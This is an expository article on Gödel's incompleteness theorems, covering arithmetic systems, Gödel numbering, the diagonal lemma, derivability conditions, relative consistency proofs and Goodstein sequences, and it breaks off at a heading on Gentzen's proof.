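# What Gödel's incompleteness theorems show about consistency proofs and formal guarantees

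## Formal systems, proofs and consistency

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are two results in mathematical logic that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931, in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica And Related Systems*. They concern formal systems, in which one derives theorems from fixed axioms by mechanical steps. The first theorem is that any consistent system with a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some arithmetical sentences neither proved nor refuted. The second is that such a system cannot prove the sentence that standardly expresses its own consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out that a sentence one system cannot prove is a theorem of some other system, if only because one can adopt it as an axiom. The theorems therefore do not show that some truths lie beyond all proof, although they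 are commonly misread that way. Most misunderstandings of the theorems come from an imprecise understanding of the words "system", "prove" and "consistent", which all have exact meanings here.

### Derivations and contradictions

A formal system, or theory, consists of a language, a set of axioms and some inference rules. The language determines which strings of symbols are formulas. There may be infinitely many axioms, but a computer must be able to check whether a given formula is an axiom and whether a given text is a proof. Gödel wrote in 1931 of "a few mechanical rules". A few years later, logicians, chiefly Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, defined "mechanical" exactly, which made it possible to state the incompleteness theorems for formal systems in general.

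A derivation is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. Suppose the language has a symbol 0 and a stroke for "the next number", so that 0′ is 1 and 0″ is 2, and that its axioms include x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′. Putting 0′ for x and 0 for y in the second axiom gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′. The first axiom gives 0′ + 0 = 0′. Replacing equals with equals then gives 0′ + 0′ = 0″, which means 1 + 1 = 2. A reader could check every step without knowing what a number is.

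A system is consistent if no derivation in it ends in a contradiction. If a system proves both A and not-A, it also proves every other sentence B, because "A or B" follows from A, and B follows from "A or B" together with not-A. Chow's *The Consistency of Arithmetic* therefore offers an equivalent definition, that a system is consistent if there is at least one statement it does not prove. In arithmetic, the usual choice is 0 = 1.

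A formal system is complete if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language. An inconsistent system is trivially complete, since it proves every sentence, but some consistent systems are complete too. Mojżesz Presburger found one in 1929 for the whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, and Alfred Tarski later found one for the real numbers with both operations.

A system is sound if everything it proves is true of the objects it is meant to describe. A sound system is consistent, since a contradiction is never true. But a consistent system can be unsound, and an example can be built from the weakest of the standard arithmetical systems.

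### Four systems, from weak to strong

Robinson arithmetic, or Q, has seven axioms. Two are the addition axioms above, and two more define multiplication: x × 0 = 0 and x × y′ = (x × y) + x. Under the remaining three, 0 is not the successor of any number, different numbers have different successors, and every number except 0 is a successor. Q proves every correct equation between particular numbers and refutes every incorrect one.

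Q cannot prove many simple general statements, such as that no number is its own successor. This can be shown by adding one object, ∞, to the natural numbers and setting ∞′ = ∞, ∞ × 0 = 0, and every other sum or product involving ∞ equal to ∞. All seven axioms still hold in this enlarged structure, but ∞ is its own successor. Adding "some number is its own successor" to Q as an eighth axiom therefore gives a system that is consistent but proves a false statement about the natural numbers.

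Q lacks induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and the successor of every number with the property also has it, then every number has it. Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) adds induction for formulas without quantifiers ("for all" and "there is"), together with defining equations for all the primitive recursive functions. These are, roughly, the functions, such as exponentiation, that a program can compute using only loops whose number of rounds is known before they start. A short induction in PRA proves that no number is its own successor. One axiom of Q implies that 0 is not its own successor, and another implies that if x is not, then neither is x′. PRA is also strong enough to develop the theory of formulas and derivations, so logicians often use it as neutral ground for studying more contested systems.

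Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard theory of the natural numbers. It allows induction for every formula in the language of arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, PA is as strong as set theory without the axiom that an infinite set exists.

ZFC, the usual axiom system for set theory, includes that axiom, and almost all ordinary mathematics can be carried out in it. Its language has no symbols for addition and multiplication, but one can define the natural numbers as certain sets and translate arithmetic into statements about them, so Gödel's theorems apply to ZFC.

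### Formulas as numbers

PA speaks only of numbers, so it is not obvious how a sentence of PA could concern proofs. Gödel's device was to give every formula a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* works through a simple version, in which the symbol 0 gets the number 1, the stroke gets 2 and the equals sign gets 5. The formula 0 = 0 then becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. To pack the sequence into one number, use its members as exponents of the successive primes 2, 3 and 5:

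2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2 × 243 × 5 = 2,430.

Every number above 1 factors into primes in exactly one way, so decoding is also mechanical. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2 and so the expression 0′. The false formula 0 = 0′, or 0 = 1, has the number 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ × 7² = 119,070.

A derivation is a list of formulas, so it can be coded in the same way, with the codes of the formulas as exponents. The numbers become very large (a derivation whose only line is 0 = 0 has the code 2 to the power 2,430, which has 732 digits), but nobody needs to write them out. "x is the code of a derivation of the formula with code y" is now a relation between two numbers, which a program can check by factoring x and inspecting the lines. Arithmetic has a formula for this relation, usually written Prf(x, y). The formula "there is an x such that Prf(x, y)" is the provability predicate. The consistency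 of a system T can then be expressed as an arithmetical sentence, Con(T), which states that no number x is the code of a derivation in T of 0 = 1. The code of 0 = 1 is 119,070, so Con(T) is true exactly when no x stands in the relation Prf to 119,070.

### What a search can settle

Con(T) is a Π1 sentence, which says that every natural number passes some mechanical check. A Σ1 sentence says that at least one number does. The German mathematician David Hilbert used examples that fit both in his 1925 lecture, printed as Hilbert (1926), *On the infinite*. "For every a, a + 1 = 1 + a" is Π1. His Σ1 example was the statement that there is a prime greater than p, where p is the largest prime then known, a 39-digit number. Hilbert contrasted this with Euclid's sharper result that such a prime lies between p + 1 and p! + 1 (p! is the product of all numbers from 1 to p). Euclid's result abbreviates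 a long but finite list of alternatives, whereas the first statement sets no limit on the search.

If a Σ1 sentence is true, a search will eventually find a number that passes the check, and that calculation can be turned into a proof even in Q. If a Π1 sentence is false, a search will eventually find a counterexample, and Q can refute the sentence. If a Π1 sentence is true, the search for a counterexample never ends, and Q may be unable to prove the sentence. For example, Q proves for each particular number that it is not its own successor, but does not prove the general statement that no number is its own successor.

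Suppose we add "some number is its own successor" to Q as an eighth axiom. The resulting system proves this false Σ1 sentence but also refutes every instance of it. Logicians exclude such systems by requiring 1-consistency, which means that a system proves no false Σ1 sentence. This requirement is stronger than consistency and weaker than soundness.

A sentence is independent of a system when the system neither proves nor refutes it. For example, "no number is its own successor" is independent of Q. Independence is relative to the system, and PRA proves this same sentence in two lines. An undecidable problem, by contrast, is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions that no single algorithm answers correctly in every case. One example is the family of questions "Is the sentence with code n a theorem of PA?", with one question for each n. A single question is never undecidable in this sense,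 because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly. Much of the confusion between the two terms comes from older usage, including Gödel's own title, in which "undecidable" means independent.

The two ideas are still connected. A program can list every derivation in PA. If PA were consistent and complete, the program would eventually reach a derivation of any given sentence or of its negation, and so would answer every question in the family. No program can do that, so if PA is consistent, it is incomplete.

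The object ∞ shows that a structure can satisfy a system's axioms and still contain things other than the standard numbers, which are the ones that counting up from 0 eventually reaches. Induction rules out ∞, but not all such objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* (2007) gives the usual construction of others, by adding to PA a new name c and the infinitely many axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. A derivation of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, and a large enough standard number would satisfy those, so no contradiction arises if PA is consistent. Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929, which is about logic as a whole and not the completeness of a theory, implies that every consistent set of axioms of this kind has a model, a structure in which they all hold. In such a model c is a non-standard number, larger than every standard one.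 A sentence that begins "there is a number such that" can therefore hold in some model of PA although no standard number makes it true.

### Why Hilbert wanted a consistency proof

Consistency became urgent because mathematicians had found contradictions. In the late nineteenth century Georg Cantor's set theory treated infinite collections as finished wholes, and reasoning that looked normal then led to paradoxes, the best known being Bertrand Russell's about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Gottlob Frege and Richard Dedekind, who had tried to build arithmetic on logic alone, gave up their positions. L. E. J. Brouwer, and for a time Hilbert's former student Hermann Weyl, concluded that some of the usual ways of reasoning about infinite totalities were unjustified. Hilbert thought that abandoning these methods would sacrifice far too much, so he wanted to keep them and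 prove that they would not lead to contradictions.

The usual way to show that axioms are consistent is to find a structure that satisfies them. Hilbert had done this for geometry by interpreting it in the plane of real numbers. But that proof assumes that the theory of the real numbers is consistent, and at some point there is no simpler theory left to appeal to, so a direct proof was needed. In 1921 Hilbert proposed to formalize classical mathematics in axiomatic systems and then prove those systems consistent using only restricted, "finitary" means (Zach, 2005, *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*).

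Finitary reasoning deals with concrete signs that one can survey completely, such as the numerals 1, 11 and 111. The equation 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 means that two ways of joining strokes give the same string. A general law such as a + 1 = 1 + a is also acceptable if it is read as a claim about any given numeral, not about an infinite totality. Hilbert compared the rest of mathematics to the imaginary number i and the points at infinity in geometry, which are "ideal" additions that make the laws simpler. He considered such additions legitimate as long as they cause no contradiction. Formalization allows this condition to be stated in finitary terms, because a derivation is itself a string of signs. The claim that no derivation ends in 1 ≠ 1 is therefore of the same kind as the claim that no two numerals a and b satisfy a² = 2b².

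According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, a consistency proof would need an operation that transforms any given derivation into one of a special, simple form, a proof that the operation always succeeds, and a proof that no derivation of that form ends in a contradiction. *Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (2026) reconstructs the version Hilbert had in mind, in which the operation turns derivations in the full infinitary system into derivations in its finitary part.

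Weyl objected that consistency is not truth, and asked why anyone should believe a theory merely because it never contradicts itself. For Π1 sentences, consistency is a good reason if the system contains Q, because every Π1 sentence that such a system proves is true. Suppose the system proves, with whatever infinitary machinery, that every number passes some check, but some number n fails it. A finite calculation shows the failure, and the system can reproduce that calculation, so it proves a contradiction. Consistency does not guarantee the truth of the Σ1 sentences a system proves, as Q with its false eighth axiom shows, so Weyl's objection holds for them.

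Hilbert never said exactly which methods are finitary. Most logicians follow William Tait in identifying them with what PRA can prove, though Charles Parsons has argued for less and Georg Kreisel for as much as PA. On any of these readings, the plan was to prove a strong system consistent using one that is no stronger, and usually much weaker. A system's proof of its own consistency would reassure nobody by itself, since, as Chow remarks, someone who doubts a system has no reason to trust what it proves about itself. But whether such a proof exists matters to Hilbert's plan, because PA proves everything PRA proves, so a finitary proof of Con(PA) would also be a proof of Con(PA) in PA. In 1928 Hilbert told a congress in Bologna that his collaborators had already established the consistency of number theory. By the autumn of 1930 Gödel had found that PA cannot prove Con(PA) if PA is consistent.

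## Why a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency

Gödel discovered his theorems while working on part of Hilbert's program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he tried in 1930 to prove the consistency of second-order arithmetic, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers that covers ordinary analysis, using only the methods of arithmetic. He needed a definition of truth for arithmetical sentences, but paradoxes such as the Liar ("this sentence is false") led him to conclude that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. A formula of arithmetic does define provability, so the provable sentences cannot be exactly the true ones. If every provable sentence is true, then some true sentences have no proof. This argument does not produce a particular unprovable sentence. It also relies on truth, a notion that some of the philosophers around Gödel in Vienna thought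 suspicious or even nonsensical, so he worked out a version that uses only facts about derivations.

Gödel told the philosopher Rudolf Carnap about his results on 26 August 1930, and announced the first theorem in a discussion remark at a conference in Königsberg on 7 September. John von Neumann, who was in the audience and working on Hilbert's program, saw its importance at once. On 20 November he wrote to Gödel that he had found a "remarkable" corollary, the unprovability of consistency. Gödel had found it too, and had already sent off the final version of his paper, which appeared in January 1931. The paper only sketches the proof of the second theorem. Gödel promised the details in a later work but never published them, as Kurahashi (2019) points out in *A note on derivability conditions*.

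### The diagonal lemma

Both proofs need a sentence that is equivalent to its own unprovability. The tool for building it is the diagonal lemma. Write "T ⊢ A" for "T proves A", and ⌜A⌝ for the code number of A. Let T be a formal system that contains Q, and let A(x) be any formula with one free variable, such as "x is even". According to the lemma, there is a sentence D such that

T ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

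If A(x) is "x is even", for example, then T proves that D holds exactly when D's own code is even.

The proof uses an operation called diagonalization, which replaces a formula's variable with the formula's own code. If "x is even" has the code n, its diagonalization is the sentence "n is even". Let diag be the function that takes the code of a formula to the code of its diagonalization. Computing diag means decoding the formula, making one substitution and encoding the result, with no open-ended search. Q can reproduce every calculation of this kind, so there is a formula Diag(x, y) such that, for each number m, Q proves that diag(m) is the only y for which Diag(m, y) holds.

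*Back to Basics* (Smith, 2009) then proves the lemma in a few lines. Let B(x) be the formula "for every y, if Diag(x, y), then A(y)", and let b be its code. Let D be B(b), which is the sentence "for every y, if Diag(b, y), then A(y)". D is the diagonalization of B(x), so diag(b) is ⌜D⌝, the code of D. Q proves that this number is the only y for which Diag(b, y) holds. Q therefore proves that D is equivalent to A(⌜D⌝), as the lemma states.

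This construction is not circular, because D contains a numeral for b, the code of another, shorter formula. D refers to its own code only as the result of a calculation that starts from b.

### The first theorem

Write □A for the sentence "there is an x such that Prf(x, ⌜A⌝)", which expresses that T proves A. Applying the lemma to the formula "no x stands in the relation Prf to y" gives a sentence G, the Gödel sentence of T, such that

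T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G.

The lemma guarantees that T proves G and ¬□G have the same truth value. It does not guarantee that they have the same meaning, so it does not justify the common description of G as a sentence that asserts its own unprovability.

Suppose T is consistent and proves G. Then some number n codes a derivation of G. A finite calculation confirms this, so T proves Prf(n, ⌜G⌝), and therefore □G. But T also proves ¬□G, because it proves both G and the equivalence G ↔ ¬□G. This makes T inconsistent, contrary to the assumption. So a consistent T does not prove G.

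Suppose that T is 1-consistent and refutes G. By the equivalence, T then proves □G. But T is consistent, so by the argument just given it does not prove G, which means that no number codes a derivation of G. □G is therefore a false Σ1 sentence, which a 1-consistent T cannot prove. So a 1-consistent T does not refute G either, and G is independent of T.

Gödel assumed a somewhat stronger condition than 1-consistency, called ω-consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency alone is enough for incompleteness if a different provability predicate is used to construct a different undecidable sentence.

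If T is consistent, G is also true. Since T does not prove G, no number codes a derivation of G. For the standard formula Prf, the sentence "no x stands in the relation Prf to ⌜G⌝" is therefore true. If we build G by the recipe above, Q proves that G is equivalent to this sentence. The axioms of Q are true of the natural numbers, so the equivalence is true, and so is G. The reason usually given is shorter, namely that G asserts its own unprovability and is in fact unprovable. Smith warns against this shortcut, because a formula can behave correctly in T's calculations about derivations and still not express provability.

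The conclusion is conditional, so anyone who wants to assert G must first be satisfied that T is consistent. The philosopher J. R. Lucas overlooked this in 1961 when he argued that minds are not machines because, for any given machine, we can see the truth of a sentence it cannot prove. The standard reply, which goes back to Hilary Putnam, is that we can see that the sentence is true only if we can see that the machine's system is consistent, and nobody has a general method for that.

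### Three conditions on provability

The second theorem comes from carrying out the first half of this argument inside T. In outline, T proves "if T is consistent, then T does not prove G", and "T does not prove G" is equivalent to G. If T also proved its own consistency, it would therefore prove G, which a consistent T does not.

For this to work, T must be able to prove some basic facts about its own provability predicate. Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave the first detailed proof in 1939, in the second volume of their *Grundlagen der Mathematik*, using a rather awkward list of such facts. After that, serious opposition to Gödel's results disappeared among people working in mathematical logic. The list in use today has three conditions. According to Kurahashi, D1 and D2 go back to Hilbert and Bernays. Martin Löb added D3 in 1955 for a theorem of his own, about when a system can prove that the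 provability of A implies A. For all sentences A and B:

- D1: if T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A. Whatever T proves, T also proves to be provable.
- D2: T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). T proves that provability respects modus ponens, the rule that takes us from A and "if A, then B" to B.
- D3: T ⊢ □A → □□A. T proves that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable. This is D1 stated inside T.

The proof of the first theorem already gave the argument for D1. If T proves A, some number codes the derivation, and T can prove that it does. D2 holds because writing a derivation of A after a derivation of A → B, and then adding B as a last line, gives a derivation of B. T must prove that this works for all derivations at once, which normally takes induction.

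D3 is the hardest to establish. The sentence □A is Σ1, and Q proves every true Σ1 sentence. T has to prove this fact about itself, which means proving S → □S for every Σ1 sentence S. D3 is the case in which S is □A. Textbooks often leave out much of this work, but computers have now checked all of it. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, proved both theorems in Lean, a program that verifies every inference step. Lawrence Paulson had already done so in another such program, but with finite sets in place of numbers. Working directly with derivations would have meant handling a formal system inside a formal system inside Lean. Saitou and Noguchi avoided most of this by reasoning about an arbitrary model of the axioms, since the completeness theorem guarantees that whatever holds in every model has a derivation.

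### The second theorem

Con(T) is the sentence ¬□(0 = 1). With the three conditions, T proves Con(T) → G in eight steps:

1. T ⊢ G → ¬□G. This is one half of the equivalence that defines G.
2. T ⊢ □(G → ¬□G), by D1.
3. T ⊢ □G → □¬□G, by D2.
4. T ⊢ □G → □□G, by D3.
5. T ⊢ □¬□G → (□□G → □(0 = 1)). Logic alone gives ¬□G → (□G → 0 = 1), since a contradiction implies everything. One use of D1 and two of D2 turn this into line 5.
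6. T ⊢ □G → □(0 = 1), from lines 3, 4 and 5.
7. T ⊢ ¬□(0 = 1) → ¬□G, by reversing line 6.
8. T ⊢ Con(T) → G, from line 7, the definition of Con(T) and the other half of the equivalence.

Lines 3 and 4 correspond to the two steps of the earlier argument. If T proves G, it proves that G is unprovable (line 3) and that G is provable (line 4), so it proves a contradiction (line 6).

Suppose that T proves Con(T). Then T also proves G, by line 8. But by the first theorem, a consistent T does not prove G. So if T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T). The argument also gives a mechanical way to extend any derivation of Con(T) in T to a derivation of 0 = 1 in T.

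T also proves the converse, G → Con(T). The sentence 0 = 1 implies everything, including G, so D1 and D2 give □(0 = 1) → □G. The contrapositive is ¬□G → Con(T), and ¬□G is equivalent to G. T therefore proves that the Gödel sentence, which looks artificial, is equivalent to a statement that mathematicians had been trying to prove for a decade. A 1-consistent T does not refute G, so it does not refute Con(T) either.

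Adding Con(T) to T as an axiom does not remove the problem. The new system, T + Con(T), proves that T is consistent, but it is also a formal system with enough arithmetic for the theorem to apply. If it is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. The same is true of every further consistent extension whose axioms a machine can recognise.

### Which condition is dispensable

In 1973 the logician Robert Jeroslow proved a version of the second theorem using fewer conditions. Reference works differ about which condition he removed, partly because they number the conditions differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his proof does without D3, but its D3 is the modus ponens condition, which is D2 here. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) also says that the proof keeps D1 and D2 and drops D3, which is correct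 only under the encyclopedia's numbering.

Jeroslow (1973) wrote in *Redundancies in the Hilbert-Bernays derivability conditions for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* that versions of Hilbert and Bernays' third condition are crucial, and that their first and second can be dropped. Their third condition, like D3, concerns T's ability to prove that its own calculations are provable. Their first is a weak form of D2. So Jeroslow dropped D2 and kept a strengthened D3.

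His proof uses a sentence J that T proves equivalent to the provability of J's own negation (T ⊢ J ↔ □¬J). In Kurahashi's version, J is a Σ1 sentence, and the strengthened D3 is T ⊢ S → □S for every Σ1 sentence S. T therefore proves that J implies □J, and by the choice of J it also proves that J implies □¬J. Suppose T proves that no sentence is both provable and refutable. Then T proves ¬J. By D1 it also proves □¬J, and hence J, so T is inconsistent.

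Kurahashi showed that T proves the consistency statement for some Σ1 provability predicate satisfying D1 and D2, so some form of D3 is necessary. T also proves consistency for another such predicate that satisfies D1 and the ordinary D3, so Jeroslow needed the stronger form of D3.

Popescu and Traytel (2021), in *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, found a gap in Jeroslow's argument when they checked it by computer. The argument switches between two sentences that T proves equivalent but that have different codes. Without D2, T may not prove that one is provable if and only if the other is. Popescu and Traytel give two alternative repairs. The first adds a weak form of D2 that covers only equivalent sentences. The second gives the language a function symbol for each calculation the proof needs, so that the two sentences become one.

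Jeroslow's proof also has a weaker conclusion. It shows that T does not prove "no sentence is both provable and refutable", whereas the standard proof shows that T does not prove ¬□(0 = 1). For the standard provability predicate the two statements are equivalent, and T proves neither. But Kurahashi constructed a predicate that meets Jeroslow's conditions and for which T proves ¬□(0 = 1). In 1931 Gödel used a third formulation, that some formula is unprovable, and for some unusual predicates T can prove this statement even when D1, D2 and D3 all hold. The conditions are therefore best seen as a convenient way to prove the theorem for the standard predicate, not as a definition of what it means to express provability.

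### Recognisable axioms

Both theorems require that a machine can recognise the axioms of T. Without this requirement the first theorem is false. The theory whose axioms are all the true sentences of arithmetic is consistent, contains Q and is complete, because for every sentence either it or its negation is true. But no program can tell which sentences are its axioms, so nobody could check a proof in it. The second theorem does not apply to this theory, because writing its consistency statement in the usual way would require a formula that picks out the codes of true sentences, and Gödel found in 1930 that arithmetic has no such formula.

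### Enough arithmetic

The two theorems need different amounts of arithmetic. The first requires T to be able to carry out particular calculations. Saitou and Noguchi proved the first theorem for 1-consistent systems that contain R₀, which is even weaker than Q. The axioms of R₀ are the correct sums and products of particular numbers, the statements that different numerals stand for different numbers, and, for each n, the statement that the numbers below n are exactly 0, 1 and so on up to n − 1. R₀ has no general laws of addition or multiplication.

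For the second theorem, T must also be able to prove general statements about its own derivations. Saitou and Noguchi's version assumes IΣ₁, which is PA with induction only for Σ1 formulas and is essentially as strong as PRA. Q has no induction, and according to *Derivability conditions for Robinson arithmetic*, a post on a logicians' mailing list, it fails to satisfy derivability condition D3. Q still does not prove its own consistency, but A. Bezboruah and J. C. Shepherdson needed a different and more laborious proof to show this in 1976.

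Georg Kreisel had argued that such a result would mean little, because Q is too weak for its provability formula to count as expressing provability. *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson* (2026) rejects this argument and treats the question about Q as legitimate. The dispute does not affect PRA, PA or ZFC, where the three conditions hold.

Multiplication matters because the proofs depend on coding sequences of numbers. The codes in the previous section used powers of primes, but the language of PA has no symbol for powers, so Gödel used remainders instead. For example, the formula 0 = 0 corresponds to the sequence 1, 5, 1, which can be coded by the pair of numbers 1,331 and 6. Dividing 1,331 by 1 + 6, 1 + 2 × 6 and 1 + 3 × 6, which are 7, 13 and 19, leaves the remainders 1, 5 and 1. Every finite sequence has a pair like this. Addition and multiplication are enough to express these remainders,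 because c divided by m leaves the remainder r exactly when r is smaller than m and c = q × m + r for some q.

Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the natural numbers with addition only, has no such coding. It can express 3x as x + x + x, but it cannot express the product of two variables. Any set of numbers its formulas can define follows a repeating pattern from some point on, as the even numbers do, so no formula defines the squares or the primes, let alone the codes of derivations. The theory is complete. It is also decidable, meaning that an algorithm determines whether any given sentence is a theorem. The algorithm removes quantifiers one at a time. For example, it replaces "there is a y such that y + y = x" with "x is divisible by 2". Eventually only statements about particular numbers remain, which can be checked by calculation. The theory of the positive integers with multiplication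 only, which Thoralf Skolem studied in 1930, is also complete.

Tarski's complete theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication, usually called the theory of real closed fields, is decidable too. One can again remove quantifiers. For example, "there is an x such that x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0. Gödel's theorems don't apply to this theory, even though the natural numbers are among the reals, because none of its formulas picks out the natural numbers. A formula with one variable can define only a finite collection of points and intervals, and the natural numbers are infinitely many separate points. The theory therefore cannot restrict a statement to the natural numbers, so it cannot express claims about codes and derivations. Tarski also showed that Euclidean geometry, in its standard first-order form, is complete and decidable.

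### Consistency and 1-consistency

An inconsistent system proves everything, so a derivation of Con(T) inside T is no evidence that T is consistent. If T has enough arithmetic, the derivation shows that T is inconsistent. In July 1932 Alonzo Church suggested in a letter to Gödel that the theorems would not apply to his new system of logic. Stephen Kleene and J. B. Rosser later proved Church's system inconsistent.

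Consistency alone does not prevent a system from refuting its Gödel sentence. Let S be PA with ¬Con(PA) as an extra axiom. If PA is consistent, then so is S, because a contradiction in S would give a proof of Con(PA) in PA. Every derivation in PA is also a derivation in S, and PA can prove this. So S proves ¬Con(S) even though it is consistent, and it therefore refutes its Gödel sentence, which is equivalent to Con(S). S is not 1-consistent, since ¬Con(PA) is a false Σ1 sentence. In any model of S, the number that supposedly codes a derivation of 0 = 1 is non-standard, so it corresponds to no actual derivation.

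A step that is valid for PA can therefore fail for other consistent systems. In *Computability and Incompleteness*, Norrish (2025) lists as a property of PA that it proves A whenever it proves □A, and uses this to show that PA does not refute G. S lacks this property, because it proves □(0 = 1) but does not prove 0 = 1.

The same system shows why Smith's warning about the truth of G matters. S refutes both 0 = 1 and the statement that 0 = 1 is unprovable in S. It therefore proves that 0 = 1 is equivalent to its own unprovability in S, just as it does for a Gödel sentence. S does not prove 0 = 1 either, yet the sentence is false.

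## Consistency proofs from outside the system, and what each assumes

A proof of Con(T) inside T would give no reason to trust T, since an inconsistent T also proves Con(T). The second theorem also rules out the proof in a weaker system that Hilbert wanted. But a system that proves Con(T) doesn't have to be stronger than T, and therefore more doubtful. Torkel Franzén's essay *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* calls the belief that it must be a widespread misconception, and gives the example of arithmetic with Con(ZFC) added as an axiom. This theory proves Con(ZFC), which ZFC does not. But it has no axioms about infinite sets and fails to prove many things that ZFC proves, even about numbers, so neither theory is stronger than the other.

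Franzén's example is useless as a consistency proof because it assumes what it proves, but it does show that better ones could exist. Chow points out that one can add to PRA a principle that PA does not prove but that one can examine and accept on its own merits.

To rely on a proof of Con(T) in another system U, one need only believe that U is consistent, because Con(T) is a Π1 sentence and a consistent system that contains Q proves no false Π1 sentences. The proof therefore shows that if U is consistent, then so is T. Logicians call this a relative consistency proof.

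### From classical to intuitionistic arithmetic

Heyting arithmetic (HA) has the same arithmetical axioms as PA but replaces classical logic with the weaker intuitionistic logic, which goes back to Brouwer. In this logic, one can assert "A or B" only if one can prove A or prove B, and one can assert that a number with some property exists only if one can produce such a number. HA therefore lacks the law of excluded middle, "A or not-A".

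In 1932–33 Gödel and the German logician Gerhard Gentzen independently found a way to translate PA into HA. The translation replaces "A or B" with "not both not-A and not-B", and "there is an x such that A(x)" with "not every x is such that not-A(x)". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof Theory* (2018) explains that if PA proves a sentence, then HA proves its translation. For example, excluded middle becomes "not both not-A and not-not-A", which HA proves because it denies a contradiction. Each induction axiom becomes another induction axiom. The sentence 0 = 1 contains neither "or" nor "there is", so it stays the same, and a proof of it in PA would therefore give a proof of it in HA.

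This proof assumes that HA is consistent. An intuitionist already believes this, because the axioms and rules of HA are correct by intuitionistic standards. In February 1933 Gentzen wrote to Arend Heyting, after whom the system is named, that the result secures classical arithmetic for anyone who accepts the intuitionistic position. He added that it does not meet Hilbert's requirements, which would still call for a proof that HA is consistent. Even PA cannot prove this, since Con(HA) and the translation together would give Con(PA).

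The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Proof Theory* describes the result as a surprise. Hilbert had thought the risk lay in indirect existence proofs, which show that a number exists by refuting the assumption that none does. The translation shows that such proofs cannot introduce a contradiction if HA is consistent. It does not answer doubts about induction for formulas with many quantifiers, because HA includes it too.

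### Countdowns and the ordinal ε₀

Gentzen's proof of the consistency of PA assumes that a certain kind of countdown always ends. A countdown from a natural number n ends because there are only n smaller numbers. *Hilbert's Program and Infinity* then considers pairs of numbers. One pair is smaller than another if its first number is smaller, or if the first numbers are equal and its second is smaller. A countdown might run (1, 2), (1, 1), (1, 0), and then (0, 1,000,000), after which it can go on for another million steps. Nobody can say at the start how long it will take, but it must end, because the second number can fall only finitely many times before the first has to fall, and the first can fall only finitely many times.

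A well-ordering is an ordering in which every countdown ends, and ordinals measure the lengths of well-orderings. The natural numbers have length ω, pairs have length ω² and triples have length ω³. The pair (3, 5) corresponds to ω·3 + 5. Allowing ω in exponents gives expressions such as ω^(ω+1) + ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. The ordinal ε₀ is the first beyond all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Every ordinal below ε₀ has a finite expression of this kind, and a program can compare two such expressions by looking at the largest terms first, much as with decimal numbers.

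Chow writes these ordinals as nested brackets, with ((())) for ω, to emphasise that each is a finite string. One does not have to believe in infinite sets to understand the claim that no program prints an endless descending sequence of such strings.

### Goodstein sequences

In 1944 Reuben Goodstein turned these countdowns into a statement about ordinary numbers. Take a number and write it in base 2, with any exponents also in base 2. Replace every 2 with a 3, and subtract 1. Write the result in base 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, this gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, the first few steps are:

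| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |
| 7 | 109 | 2·7² + 7 + 4 | ω²·2 + ω + 4 |

The second entry is 26 because 2² becomes 3³, or 27, and then 1 is subtracted. The numbers keep growing for a very long time, but the sequence does reach 0. Changing the base does not affect the expression in ω in the last column, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller, so that column is a decreasing sequence of ordinals below ε₀, which must end. The sequence that starts from 4 reaches 0 when the base is 3 × 2^402,653,211 − 1, a number with more than 121 million digits.

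Goodstein's theorem is that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove this. PA can prove it for each particular starting number, because a finite calculation settles each case. Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, attributes one proof of the unprovability to E. A. Cichon. It shows that the number of steps, as a function of the starting number, eventually exceeds every function that PA can prove to have a value for every input.

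The same argument shows that ZFC and Franzén's theory, PA with Con(ZFC), differ in the arithmetic they prove. ZFC proves Goodstein's theorem, but Franzén's theory does not if ZFC is consistent, because adding a true Π1 sentence to PA does not let it prove that any faster-growing functions are total.

Goodstein almost found an unprovable statement of this kind in the 1940s. Rathjen reports that the draft Goodstein submitted in 1942 claimed that his theorem was unprovable in arithmetic. Paul Bernays, who refereed it, objected that the theorem concerned arbitrary sequences of bases, which PA cannot express, and Goodstein removed the claim. He could have met the objection by restricting the theorem to primitive recursive sequences.

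### Gentzen's proof

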